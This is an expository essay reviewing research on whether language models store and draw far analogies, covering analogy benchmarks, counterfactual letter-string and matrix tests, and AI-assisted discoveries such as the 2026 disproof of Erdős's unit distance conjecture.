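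The network was too small to memorize its training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 390 million bits, or 39 for each of the 10 million solar systems. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 possible values, so a single position takes about 26 bits, and the network could not have stored even two positions per solar system. It therefore had to learn a compact rule for orbits, and its success on new solar systems shows that it did. Yet this rule did not help it predict forces. This counts against inferring from a shortage of space alone that a network has learned a deep structure common to both tasks.

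Three language models released in 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly on a small version of the task. Vafa and colleagues gave them 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without telling them that the ten values were forces. Anyone who recognised the inverse-square law could have calculated the rest from one known value. The models had presumably read about that law many times, but mostly failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems.

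### Useful transfer without the full structure

The same study contains evidence that training can carry over to new tasks even when a network hasn't fully learned the underlying structure. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them to answer new questions about the board. They compared these networks with others trained on the same questions from random starting weights. The transformers' accuracies were as follows.

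| Question | No Othello training | After Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white tiles? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more tiles in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more tiles on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped, although by the paper's measures it did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made it worse at telling different boards apart. Across five types of network, those that scored better on these measures tended to answer the new questions better. With only five types, this is limited support for using the measures to predict transfer.

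The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense for networks trained to predict moves, since differences that do not affect the next move are of little immediate use for that task.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to group situations that are described in similar words. A compost heap and an atom bomb have the same feedback but are mostly described in different words. If language models behave like the Othello networks, training on next-token prediction would do little to make them group the two, except where writers describe the feedback itself in similar terms.

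### A schema or a general skill

A benefit that carries over from one subject to another need not come from analogy. A model trained on computer code might get better at reasoning about law because it has learned to keep track of nested statements, a general skill that helps with almost any long text. A transferred schema, by contrast, should help only with subjects that have the same relational pattern.

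Researchers have started to use artificial sequences without subject matter to separate the contributions of different training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used sequences generated by simple algorithms and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Certain kinds of sequence improved specific abilities in later training. This suggests that what carried over depended on the structure of the data, and that the benefit was not just a general effect of earlier training.

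*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extends this to larger models and ordinary material. Models that first trained on a small amount of abstract, rule-generated data later learned better from natural language, code or mathematics. The abstract data shares no facts and hardly any vocabulary with these subjects, so the learning carried over further than in any of the influence studies. But the models learned ways of handling sequences from the abstract data, and this helped them in several quite different subjects, which suggests general skills more than a schema such as positive feedback.

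To measure the transfer of a schema, researchers could train two copies of a model on invented subjects, so that neither copy could rely on earlier reading. Copy A would learn about a process with positive feedback, and copy B about an equally complicated process without it. Both would then learn a few facts about two further invented subjects and answer questions about them. One of these subjects would have positive feedback and the other would not. The benefit from the schema would be

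(A − B on the subject with feedback) − (A − B on the subject without feedback)

where A and B are the copies' scores. Suppose A scores 70% and B 55% on the subject with feedback, and A scores 60% and B 50% on the other. Copy A is then 15 points ahead on the first and 10 points ahead on the second. Only the remaining 5 points would be evidence that it had carried over the idea of feedback, because the other 10 appear even where that idea is of no use.

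## Whether models draw far analogies when asked

Asking models for analogies is a simpler way to look for them than training new models or examining their vectors. Hinton's compost heap question is one such test. Researchers have given language models many similar problems and compared their answers with people's.

### Hinton's question as an experiment

On the Sana podcast, Hinton recounts from memory how GPT-4 answered his question. He does not say how many times he asked it, and he gives no figures for his statement that most people cannot answer. The question also contains a large hint, because it names both subjects and implies that they are alike. GPT-4 therefore did not have to pick out the atom bomb from everything else it had read about.

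A good answer has at least three possible explanations. GPT-4 may have a schema for runaway feedback in its weights and use it for both subjects, as Hinton believes. It may have stored separate facts about each subject and compared them only when Hinton asked. Or its training data may have included a similar comparison, which it reworded.

Recall is hard to rule out because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text. Popular science writers had already pointed out that a cubic metre of the Sun's core produces only about as much heat as a cubic metre of compost. But a model that repeated this would give a different answer from the one Hinton reports. The comparison is about heat output, and fusion in the Sun's core does not run away, because if it speeds up, the core expands and cools, which slows it down again. An older text that compared compost with a bomb and mentioned feedback would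 weaken Hinton's argument more, but it is unknown whether GPT-4's training text included one.

Suitable controls could help to separate the explanations:

| Control | Shared schema in the weights | Comparison made while answering | Recall of similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about two subjects that no training text compares | Can succeed | Can succeed | Fails |
| Ask about two invented processes described only in the prompt | Can succeed if the schema covers them | Can succeed | Fails |
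| Let the model read about each subject alone, and compare its vectors | Same code for feedback in both | No common code needed | No common code needed |

The first control needs a model with public training text, such as OLMo 2. Researchers could ask it Hinton's question and then search the text for passages that mention compost and bombs together.

The last control is possible even within Hinton's own question. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so their vectors for "compost heap" cannot depend on the words "atom bomb" that follow. If those vectors already contained the code for feedback that the model uses for bombs, the link would not depend on the model being asked to compare the two.

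Trick questions would show how much of a model's answer comes from the hint. For example, a model that can tell feedback from ordinary heating should not answer that both are chain reactions when asked why a compost heap is like a lump of radium.

Hints can make a large difference to whether a model solves a problem. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, a classic puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also damage healthy tissue. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 did not find this solution from the puzzle alone, but it did after reading about a general who sends small groups of soldiers to a fortress along several roads because a whole army would set off the mines.

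When Webb and colleagues added two unrelated stories to the prompt, GPT-3 failed again, but it succeeded once they told it to consider the earlier stories. People had shown the same pattern in the original experiments. GPT-3 could therefore match the two situations when told to look for a match, but did not make the connection by itself, even with the right story in the prompt. The evidence is informal, since the researchers examined individual answers instead of scoring a large number. It still suggests that a good answer to Hinton's question is weak evidence that GPT-4 had made the connection before he asked.

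### GPT-3 against students

The rest of the study by Webb and colleagues started a long dispute. They gave several kinds of analogy problem to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 received no training on the problems and usually no worked examples.

A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last cell empty. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 followed by a blank, the answer is 6. Harder grids combine up to three rules or use logical operations. Webb and colleagues invented this test for their study, so GPT-3 could not have seen the problems before. GPT-3 scored above the average of 40 students on every type of grid, although the best student solved them all.

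Webb and colleagues also used letter-string problems. Asked what i j k l becomes if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people answer i j k m. The problem gets harder if the second string contains pairs of letters, runs backwards or has irrelevant letters mixed in. They call each such change a generalisation. GPT-3 again did better on average than the 57 students who took this test. Both did worse as the number of generalisations grew, and they tended to do badly on the same types of problem.

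Stories were harder for GPT-3. The researchers used a test based on stories by Gentner and colleagues. A participant reads one story and chooses which of two others is more analogous to it. The two candidates describe similar events, but only one has the same pattern of causes as the first story. When the candidates featured different characters and objects from the first story, GPT-3's choices were not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The 54 students who took this test chose correctly far more often than chance. In an early trial, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3. Of all these tests, this one is closest to the compost heap question, because it requires matching systems of causes between different subjects.

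### Altered alphabets

Letter-string puzzles date from the 1980s, so GPT-3's training data may have included discussions of them, and it certainly included the alphabet in its normal order many times. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) therefore repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 did much worse than people on almost every type of problem.

This approach follows Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which introduced the term "counterfactual tasks" for problems that change a familiar assumption but require the same reasoning. A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on the altered and usual problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people may also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they have little time.

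One of the shuffled alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t and later contains the run j r q a h v g m. Suppose q a h v becomes q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. Only the last letter of q a h v has changed, from v to m, which is two places later in this alphabet. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

Someone who worked out the rule but mistakenly applied it to the normal alphabet would answer k w b h. Someone who took the change literally, as "replace the last letter with m", would answer k w b m. That rule also fits the example, though most people would find it less satisfying.

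In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and also replaced letters with symbols that have no usual order. They used only problems without generalisations, on which GPT-3 had done best. Across all alphabets, 136 online participants averaged 75% correct, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse with the shuffled ones and worse still with symbols.

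Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could read the new alphabets. GPT-4 almost always answered correctly when asked which letter came after a given letter. It could follow the new order in a direct question but often did not use it in an analogy.

The humans and the models also made different kinds of errors. In a sample of the human participants' wrong answers, about 39% followed some other rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. The models more often gave answers that the researchers could not trace to any rule.

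### Letting the model run code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered problems test counting as well as analogy. To see that v and m are two places apart, they argued, a model has to work out the letters' positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. A model might therefore fail these problems even if it can reason by analogy.

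They tested a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions. For the problem above, it found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, counting from zero, and then moved f from 6 to 8. By the error counts in the paper, it solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. These results did not differ significantly from those of nearly 200 human participants. Without code, GPT-4 did far worse than people.

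Webb and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 might have learned the problems from Hodel and West's published set. GPT-4 did about as well with a newly shuffled alphabet. A version trained before the set was published also did about as badly as the later version when neither could use code. Recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to run code. The prompt told the version without code to give only the answer. The version with code got no such instruction and usually reasoned at length in writing before it answered. Some of the improvement may come from this reasoning rather than from better counting. A fairer test would have added a version that could reason in writing but not run code.

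Code also helped more with some types of problem than others. GPT-4 gave the expected answer to none of the 20 problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter, but 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. Sorting problems can also fit more than one rule. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule could be to sort by the shuffled alphabet or to swap the second and fourth letters. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. The researchers counted only the sorting answer as correct, so their scores partly measure whether a model prefers the same rule as they do.

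### Moved blanks and reordered answers

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. They argued that a solver only needs to know which letter comes next in a shuffled alphabet, not that b is the sixth letter. Their earlier check supports this argument for problems with steps of one letter, because GPT-4 could name the next letter. The check is weaker evidence against Webb and colleagues' point about larger steps.

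They also extended their tests to harder letter strings, digit matrices and stories. In some matrices, they put the blank in a random cell instead of the last one, and in others they replaced the digits with symbols. The scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Problem | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, no generalisation | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| Letter strings, one generalisation | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
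| Letter strings, two generalisations | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Letter strings, three generalisations | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5 | – | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1 | – | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4 | – | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Far stories, original | 78.3 | – | – | 86.1 |
| Far stories, correct answer reworded | 69.9 | – | – | 72.2 |

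The letter-string figures combine normal and altered alphabets. GPT-3 was not tested on the symbol problems with one generalisation, which makes its 33.3% look better. People's advantage is greatest on the easiest strings. With more generalisations, people, like the models, failed most problems.

The matrices give the clearest result. GPT-4 did better than people in the original format and with symbols, but its score fell by 33 percentage points when the blank moved. In a separate check, it correctly identified the position of the blank in all nine cells, so it had not simply misread the grid. A likely reason for the drop is that the missing cell comes last in the original format, so the model can solve the problem by continuing the text. When the blank is elsewhere, the model has to use the cells on both sides of it.

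GPT-4's score hardly changed when the matrices used symbols instead of digits, even though it could no longer rely on arithmetic or the usual order of digits. It must have picked up patterns such as "the same three items appear in each row" from the grid itself. A model can therefore use a relational pattern with unfamiliar items in one format and fail to use it in another.

### Stories about a mule and a record shop

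For the stories, Lewis and Mitchell used the same 18 far analogies by Gentner and colleagues. In one, a mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to get them to check, but they are too high. In the correct match, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to check, but they are too expensive. In the other candidate, the girl wants the records, can't afford them and then decides that they are probably boring. The same things happen in both candidates, but the girl's low opinion is her reason for wanting the records in the correct match and a result of her disappointment in the other.

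A June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 86% of these right, and the human participants got 78%. But the model's accuracy depended on the order of the answers. It was right in all 18 cases when the correct story came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second, whereas people did equally well with both orders.

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story, unlike the incorrect one, often follows the first story almost sentence by sentence, which offers a shortcut to the answer. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell by 14 points and people's by 8. They caution that 18 stories are too few to tell whether the rewording really hurt GPT-4's score more. GPT-4 also remained slightly more accurate than people, so the effect of answer order is better evidence of a weakness than the effect of rewording.

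Gentner's stories have been in print since the 1990s, and Lewis and Mitchell think the models' training data probably included them. GPT-4's results may therefore partly reflect recall, although the reworded versions should have reduced it.

The journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2025), has a narrower title than the earlier one. The narrower title fits the evidence, which comes from three OpenAI models that were already old when the paper appeared. Lewis and Mitchell left the testing of models trained to reason step by step for later work. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reported that children and adults easily transferred what they knew about letter strings to unfamiliar domains, while the language models it tested did not.

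### When the wrong answer looks more similar

In Gentner's far stories, neither candidate resembles the first story on the surface. Analogical Reasoning over Narratives (ARN), a benchmark from 2024, has 1,096 problems, each with a story and two candidates, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Only the correct candidate illustrates the same proverb as the story. Either candidate can be near (similar to the story on the surface) or far, which makes the choice harder in some problems than in Gentner's far stories.

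The hardest combination is a far correct answer with a near incorrect one. In one example, the original story and the incorrect candidate are both about trouble at work, but one ends in a reward and the other in a rejection. The correct candidate is about a relationship that survives hardship. A model that relied on surface similarity would choose the wrong story almost every time. The compost heap poses the same problem if the alternatives are an atom bomb and a wheelbarrow.

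According to Lewis and Mitchell, people were substantially more accurate than any model in the original tests on ARN, especially on far analogies. In 2026, Khojasteh and colleagues tested two newer but small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also built YARN, a system that uses a language model to restate each story in more general terms before comparing it with another.

YARN first has the language model split a story into events, such as "Johnny had too many projects". The model then gives each event a more abstract label, in this case "workload", and can add whether it is a struggle, an effort or a gain. Finally, a simple program searches for the best one-to-one matching between the events of two stories. It takes two events from each story at a time and scores how well they correspond by

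score = ½ [cos(a, c) + cos(b, d)]

where a and b are vectors for the labels of two events in one story, c and d are vectors for their proposed counterparts in the other, and cos is cosine similarity. If "workload" and its counterpart have a similarity of 0.8, and the other two labels 0.4, the score is 0.6. The program chooses the candidate story with the best overall matching.

| Method | Near analogies | Far analogies |
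|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning in writing | 79% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 76% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning in writing | 75% | 41% |
| Matching of events without abstract labels (Qwen) | 67% | 24% |
| Matching of abstract labels (Qwen) | 67% | 46% |
| Matching of events without abstract labels (Llama) | 66% | 20% |
| Matching of abstract labels (Llama) | 64% | 46% |

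"Near" and "far" refer here to the correct answer. Without abstract labels, the program chose the right story in only 20 to 24% of the far problems, well below chance. The vectors came from a separate small model that mostly captures similarity of wording. Adding the labels roughly doubled the score, but only brought it close to chance. The improvement suggests that the language models can often describe an event in terms that suit a distant subject.

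Labels that kept some detail worked best for near analogies, while more general labels worked best for the hardest far ones. On those hardest problems, the best score with labels for single events was only 41% for Qwen and 42% for Llama. The first version of YARN to score above chance in all four groups reduced each whole story to one short phrase, though with Llama it did so only when the language model itself compared the phrases by reasoning in writing. This fits the idea that a schema helps to connect distant subjects. But the researchers told the models to produce the abstractions, so the results do not show that training had already stored the stories' subjects under a common schema.

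The wording of the question also had a large effect. Qwen got 88% of the near problems right when the prompt gave it the sentences of each story and asked for the stories' overall messages, but 52% when the prompt asked it to match events. A person who understood why two stories were alike should move between these tasks more easily. Khojasteh and colleagues suggest that models may infer the message through learned shortcuts.

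They also question whether the benchmark tests analogy. Some pairs of stories share a proverb only because their endings correspond, and others because they show the same moral through opposite events, such as faithful and unfaithful children. Gentner's theory requires relations to match consistently, and in such pairs they may not. The researchers tried a program that detects contradictions, and it scored 60% on the hardest group, better than any of their structural methods.

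StoryAnalogy, another benchmark used to test YARN, has the opposite weakness. Its stories are short, and the correct one of four candidates often has the same grammar as the original. For example, "The judge made a sentence for the crime" is matched with "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease". Comparing graphs of the sentences' structure scored about 60% on this test, while versions of YARN with abstract labels scored at most 46% and guessing would score 25%.

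### Newer and larger models

The low scores on far analogies come from older models or models with 8 billion weights. McGovern and colleagues tested two much stronger commercial models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on stories from ARN. As in their tests of Llama, the models had to rank 20 candidate stories instead of choosing between two. The main measure was average precision. If a story has two true matches and the model ranks them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, an average of 0.83.

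Both commercial models averaged 0.82, compared with about 0.35 for the Llama models. The commercial models ranked a true match above a false one 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some language models can therefore match stories with little surface similarity, so the small models' results don't hold for language models in general.

The size of the remaining gap between near and far analogies is harder to judge because the results combine both kinds of true match. A model could reach a high average by ranking the near matches well and missing some of the far ones, so the 0.82 cannot be compared with the 41 to 52% that small models scored on far analogies. McGovern and colleagues also mention that the original three-story format was trivially easy in their preliminary experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the small models' scores on it.

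Contamination is possible here as well. The stories come from a collection published in 2022 that groups them by proverb, and ARN itself appeared in 2024. Either commercial model may have been trained on stories together with their proverbs, and could then match some of them using the memorized proverb. Testing the models on new stories, written after training ended and matched to the old ones in difficulty, would show how much memorization contributed to their scores.

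### What a correct answer implies about the weights

If a model solves far analogies consistently, whatever the wording and order, its weights must contain some general way of matching relations. The items and their order are new in symbol matrices and shuffled alphabets, so the model has to work out at least part of the match while processing the prompt. But it may well have learned the patterns themselves, such as "move one place along", as schemas during training.

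Such tests are hard to use as evidence for Hinton's claim. Researchers exclude recall by inventing new material, but a model cannot have stored a link between subjects that did not exist when it was trained. Tests with familiar subjects could reveal a stored link, but recall is much harder to exclude in those tests.

A general matching ability makes stored analogies less necessary. Suppose two domains share five relations, as in the earlier invented example. A model with a good matching procedure could store a full description of each domain, compare them when someone names the two, and report the five relations correctly. It would pass Hinton's test without having saved any bits on either domain. The procedure takes up some of the weights, but the model can use it for any pair of subjects.

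Failure is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 solved most digit matrices but did much worse when the blank was moved. A model may likewise hold information that a probe can find but a prompt does not bring out. A wrong answer about compost would therefore not prove that the model represents compost heaps and bombs separately.

Asking for an immediate answer could narrow the possibilities a little. A model that recognises the similarity only after several sentences of written reasoning probably constructed the comparison while writing. If it names feedback in its first word, it may have already stored the link, or it may have made the comparison in its layers before producing any text. Even a stored link would not show that the model formed it to save space, since small networks have learned shared structure even when they had ample spare capacity.

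## Whether models find analogies that people have missed

Hinton expects models to already hold analogies that nobody has noticed, but researchers test models on analogies they already know.

### From compression to creativity

If a model stores the feedback schema once and uses it for 300 domains, as in the earlier invented example, it would hold analogies between 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of domains. Writers have probably compared only a small fraction of these pairs, so tens of thousands of the analogies would appear in no text. But most of them would be trivial. Someone who knows that bank runs and compost heaps both feed on themselves gains little from hearing that a bank run is like a compost heap.

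To make a discovery, the model would have to recognise feedback in a subject where specialists had missed it, or find a useful schema that people don't yet have. It is less likely to learn to do this from next-token prediction. If nobody knows that a process feeds on itself, nobody has written it down, so the model can learn it only from indirect evidence, such as a table of figures that rise faster and faster.

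The model might also have learned a link without being able to state it. Training rewards a model for continuing text that people wrote, and that text doesn't include comparisons nobody has noticed. Models that learn "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A", so they could easily fail to state a link that no text contains.

Finally, people may have ignored an analogy because it is useless. A staircase is like the alphabet in that every step or letter except the last has exactly one successor, but knowing about stairs does not help anyone to spell. A creative model has to pick out the few analogies worth pursuing, and it does not learn to do this by compressing text alone.

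### Patel's question

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as asking why models that had memorised almost all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for the blog, joked that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure. His 2023 answer is consistent with Hinton's argument, because a model could store an analogy but not express it until someone asked the right question. But it doesn't explain why none of the tens of millions of serious users seemed to have asked such a question.

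The essayist Gwern suggests two reasons in *LLM Daydreaming*. A model's weights are frozen after training, so it cannot learn from its own attempts. It also does nothing between prompts, whereas people often have ideas about a problem while resting or doing something else.

Gwern proposes a daydreaming loop to fill the second gap. A program picks two facts at random and asks a model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second prompt has a model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds good results to the store of facts, where it can combine them with others. The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce.

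Almost all combinations would be useless, so the loop would be expensive. Gwern's rough upper bound is 20 times the normal cost of using a model. An exhaustive search would cost far more, since 100,000 concepts form about 5 billion pairs, and testing them at one cent each would cost $50 million.

Hinton and Gwern disagree about whether training itself links analogous subjects. Hinton thinks it does, so a suitable question should bring out the link with little searching. Gwern thinks the facts are in the weights but something still has to search for the connection. The fewer attempts a model needed to find an analogy that people had missed, the more the result would favour Hinton's view over Gwern's.

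Patel's original question is now out of date. In Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a famous open problem in geometry using tools from another branch of mathematics.

### Three criteria

An analogy should count as newly found only if it is absent from earlier text, its mapping is correct, and it leads to a new inference that someone then confirms.

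The first criterion is easy to get wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that in October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a similar mistake two months later, when two young enthusiasts announced an AI solution to Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 supposedly open conjectures, the model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

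The second criterion is that the relations hold in both domains, which specialists in each should check. In mathematics, the program Lean can check every step of a formal proof. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The third criterion excludes cases like the staircase and the alphabet. Gentner's candidate inferences are guesses, so a proof or an experiment has to confirm them.

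The analogy between a compost heap and an atom bomb meets the second criterion, but its main inference was not new. Researchers had modelled critical sizes for compost piles long before GPT-4.

### Points in the plane and number fields

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

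A grid can do better if it is shrunk. The whole-number points (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3) are all at distance 5 from the origin, and reflections bring the number of such points to 12. If the grid shrinks by a factor of five, every point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, and the grid has about 6n pairs. Erdős used larger distances that occur even more often and reached

n^(1 + C/log log n)

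where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing infinitely many arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Nine mathematicians, including specialists in combinatorics and number theory, checked the proof and gave a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

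The link between the disciplines starts with Erdős's grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a system built by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. The model replaced this field with a sequence of larger ones.

An integer in one of these larger fields has f complex coordinates, so it is a point in a space of many dimensions. After rescaling, the field contains many numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding one of these numbers to a point moves it by exactly one unit in every coordinate. The construction takes all the points in a bounded region, so many of these moves end at another point in the region. It then keeps only one coordinate of each point. That coordinate is a complex number, which is a point in the plane,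 so the result is a set of points in the plane with many pairs one unit apart.

If there are about A^f points and B^f pairs, where A and B stay fixed as f grows, the number of pairs is

n^(log B / log A)

This exponent stays above 1 if B is larger than A. With A = 100 and B = 110, for example, it would be about 1.02. The hard part is finding fields with ever more coordinates in which A and B stay fixed. Number theorists already had a way to construct them, called infinite class field towers. The simplified proof gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, raised δ to 0.014.

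| | Erdős's construction | The 2026 construction |
|---|---|---|
| Number system | Gaussian integers only | Fields with more and more coordinates |
| Prime numbers used | More and more | A fixed set |
| Region that contains the points | Grows | Stays the same size in each coordinate |
| Exponent | Falls towards 1 | Stays above 1 |

### Whether the link was new

Number theory was already part of the problem, since Erdős's grid depends on it. Researchers had also used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. A high-dimensional lattice is a natural choice for those problems, as Alon and colleagues explain, but it is a less obvious one for points in a plane.

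Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had even tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He kept their degree (roughly, the number of coordinates) within a fixed limit, because letting the degree grow often fails and is hard to reason about. Sawin points out that any fixed field gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so early attempts would have given no sign that a sequence of fields could do better.

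The new part was therefore applying this known machinery to this problem, which makes the proof more a bold generalisation than a far analogy like the one between compost and bombs. The construction still meets the first criterion, since it is not known to appear in any earlier text, and the proof meets the second.

It has also met the third. According to Quanta Magazine, four mathematicians later used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set. The set {1, 2, 3, 4}, for instance, gives seven different sums and nine different products, if a number can be paired with itself. Erdős expected at least one of these counts to grow quickly as sets get larger. The mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than he expected, though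 the question remains open for whole numbers.

Extending the method to other problems looks less promising. Sawin considered unit distances in three dimensions and the smallest number of different distances among n points, and found serious obstacles in both cases.

### How the model reached the link

OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or give it a special program for searching through proofs. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work. People still chose the question, which came from a collection of Erdős problems.

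The model's written reasoning suggests that it made the connection as it searched, rather than recalling one it already held. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, says that it ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This evidence is limited because written reasoning may leave out much of the computation behind each step.

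The search depended on knowledge in the model's weights about what class field towers can do. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's reasoning probably draws on papers about such towers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the training, so the contribution of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) is unknown.

A second system gives some evidence that the ingredients are not unique to OpenAI's model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that coordinates many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without internet access, the program reached the same central approach after 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. But the researchers ran it after OpenAI's success, so they already knew that the conjecture was false, which would have been a valuable hint if they had told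 the system.

W. T. Gowers, also among the nine, proposes a way to measure how much such hints are worth. The difficulty of a proof would depend on the shortest sequence of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the sequence contains k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possible sequences. Ten bits give 1,024 sequences, while thirty give about a billion. A surprising hint should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit if both answers seem equally likely, but four bits to an expert who gives the conjecture a 1 in 16 chance of being false.

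Gowers thinks the unit-distance proof needs a fairly short sequence. This would explain how a model that knows the literature and can make many attempts succeeded where experts had failed. His view is consistent with that of Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, who believes a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof, though nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

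The result weakens one of Gwern's two explanations. OpenAI does not report changing the model's weights while it worked, so written reasoning seems to have been enough for it to build on earlier attempts. The result does not weaken the other explanation, because the model was given a question that people had asked for 80 years. It did not find the possible link between geometry and class field towers unprompted.

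### An enzyme system that resembles CRISPR

A case from biology is closer to Patel's example. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Claude models searched DNA data with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Its DNA contains a series of short repeats.

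Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for a known enzyme and a gene for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic calls this system ART.

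The analogy between ART and CRISPR is much closer than the one between compost and bombs, because both systems consist of repeated DNA beside genes. The candidate inference is that scientists could program ART, as they program CRISPR, to act on a chosen target. Anthropic says its first experiments suggest this, but the analogy does not meet the third criterion, because ART's function is unknown and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results.

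The first criterion is in dispute. The enzyme was already known, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, and Anthropic's claim is about the repeats and the second protein. But in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a scientist at the University of Copenhagen says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's finding matches the team's work.

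If he is right, the Copenhagen team found the system first, even if Claude found it independently. If the team's work reached the agents, the finding would be closer to recall. A search of published papers might not show whether it did, because scientists can show a model their work before they publish it. The first criterion therefore has to cover private conversations with the model as well as public text.

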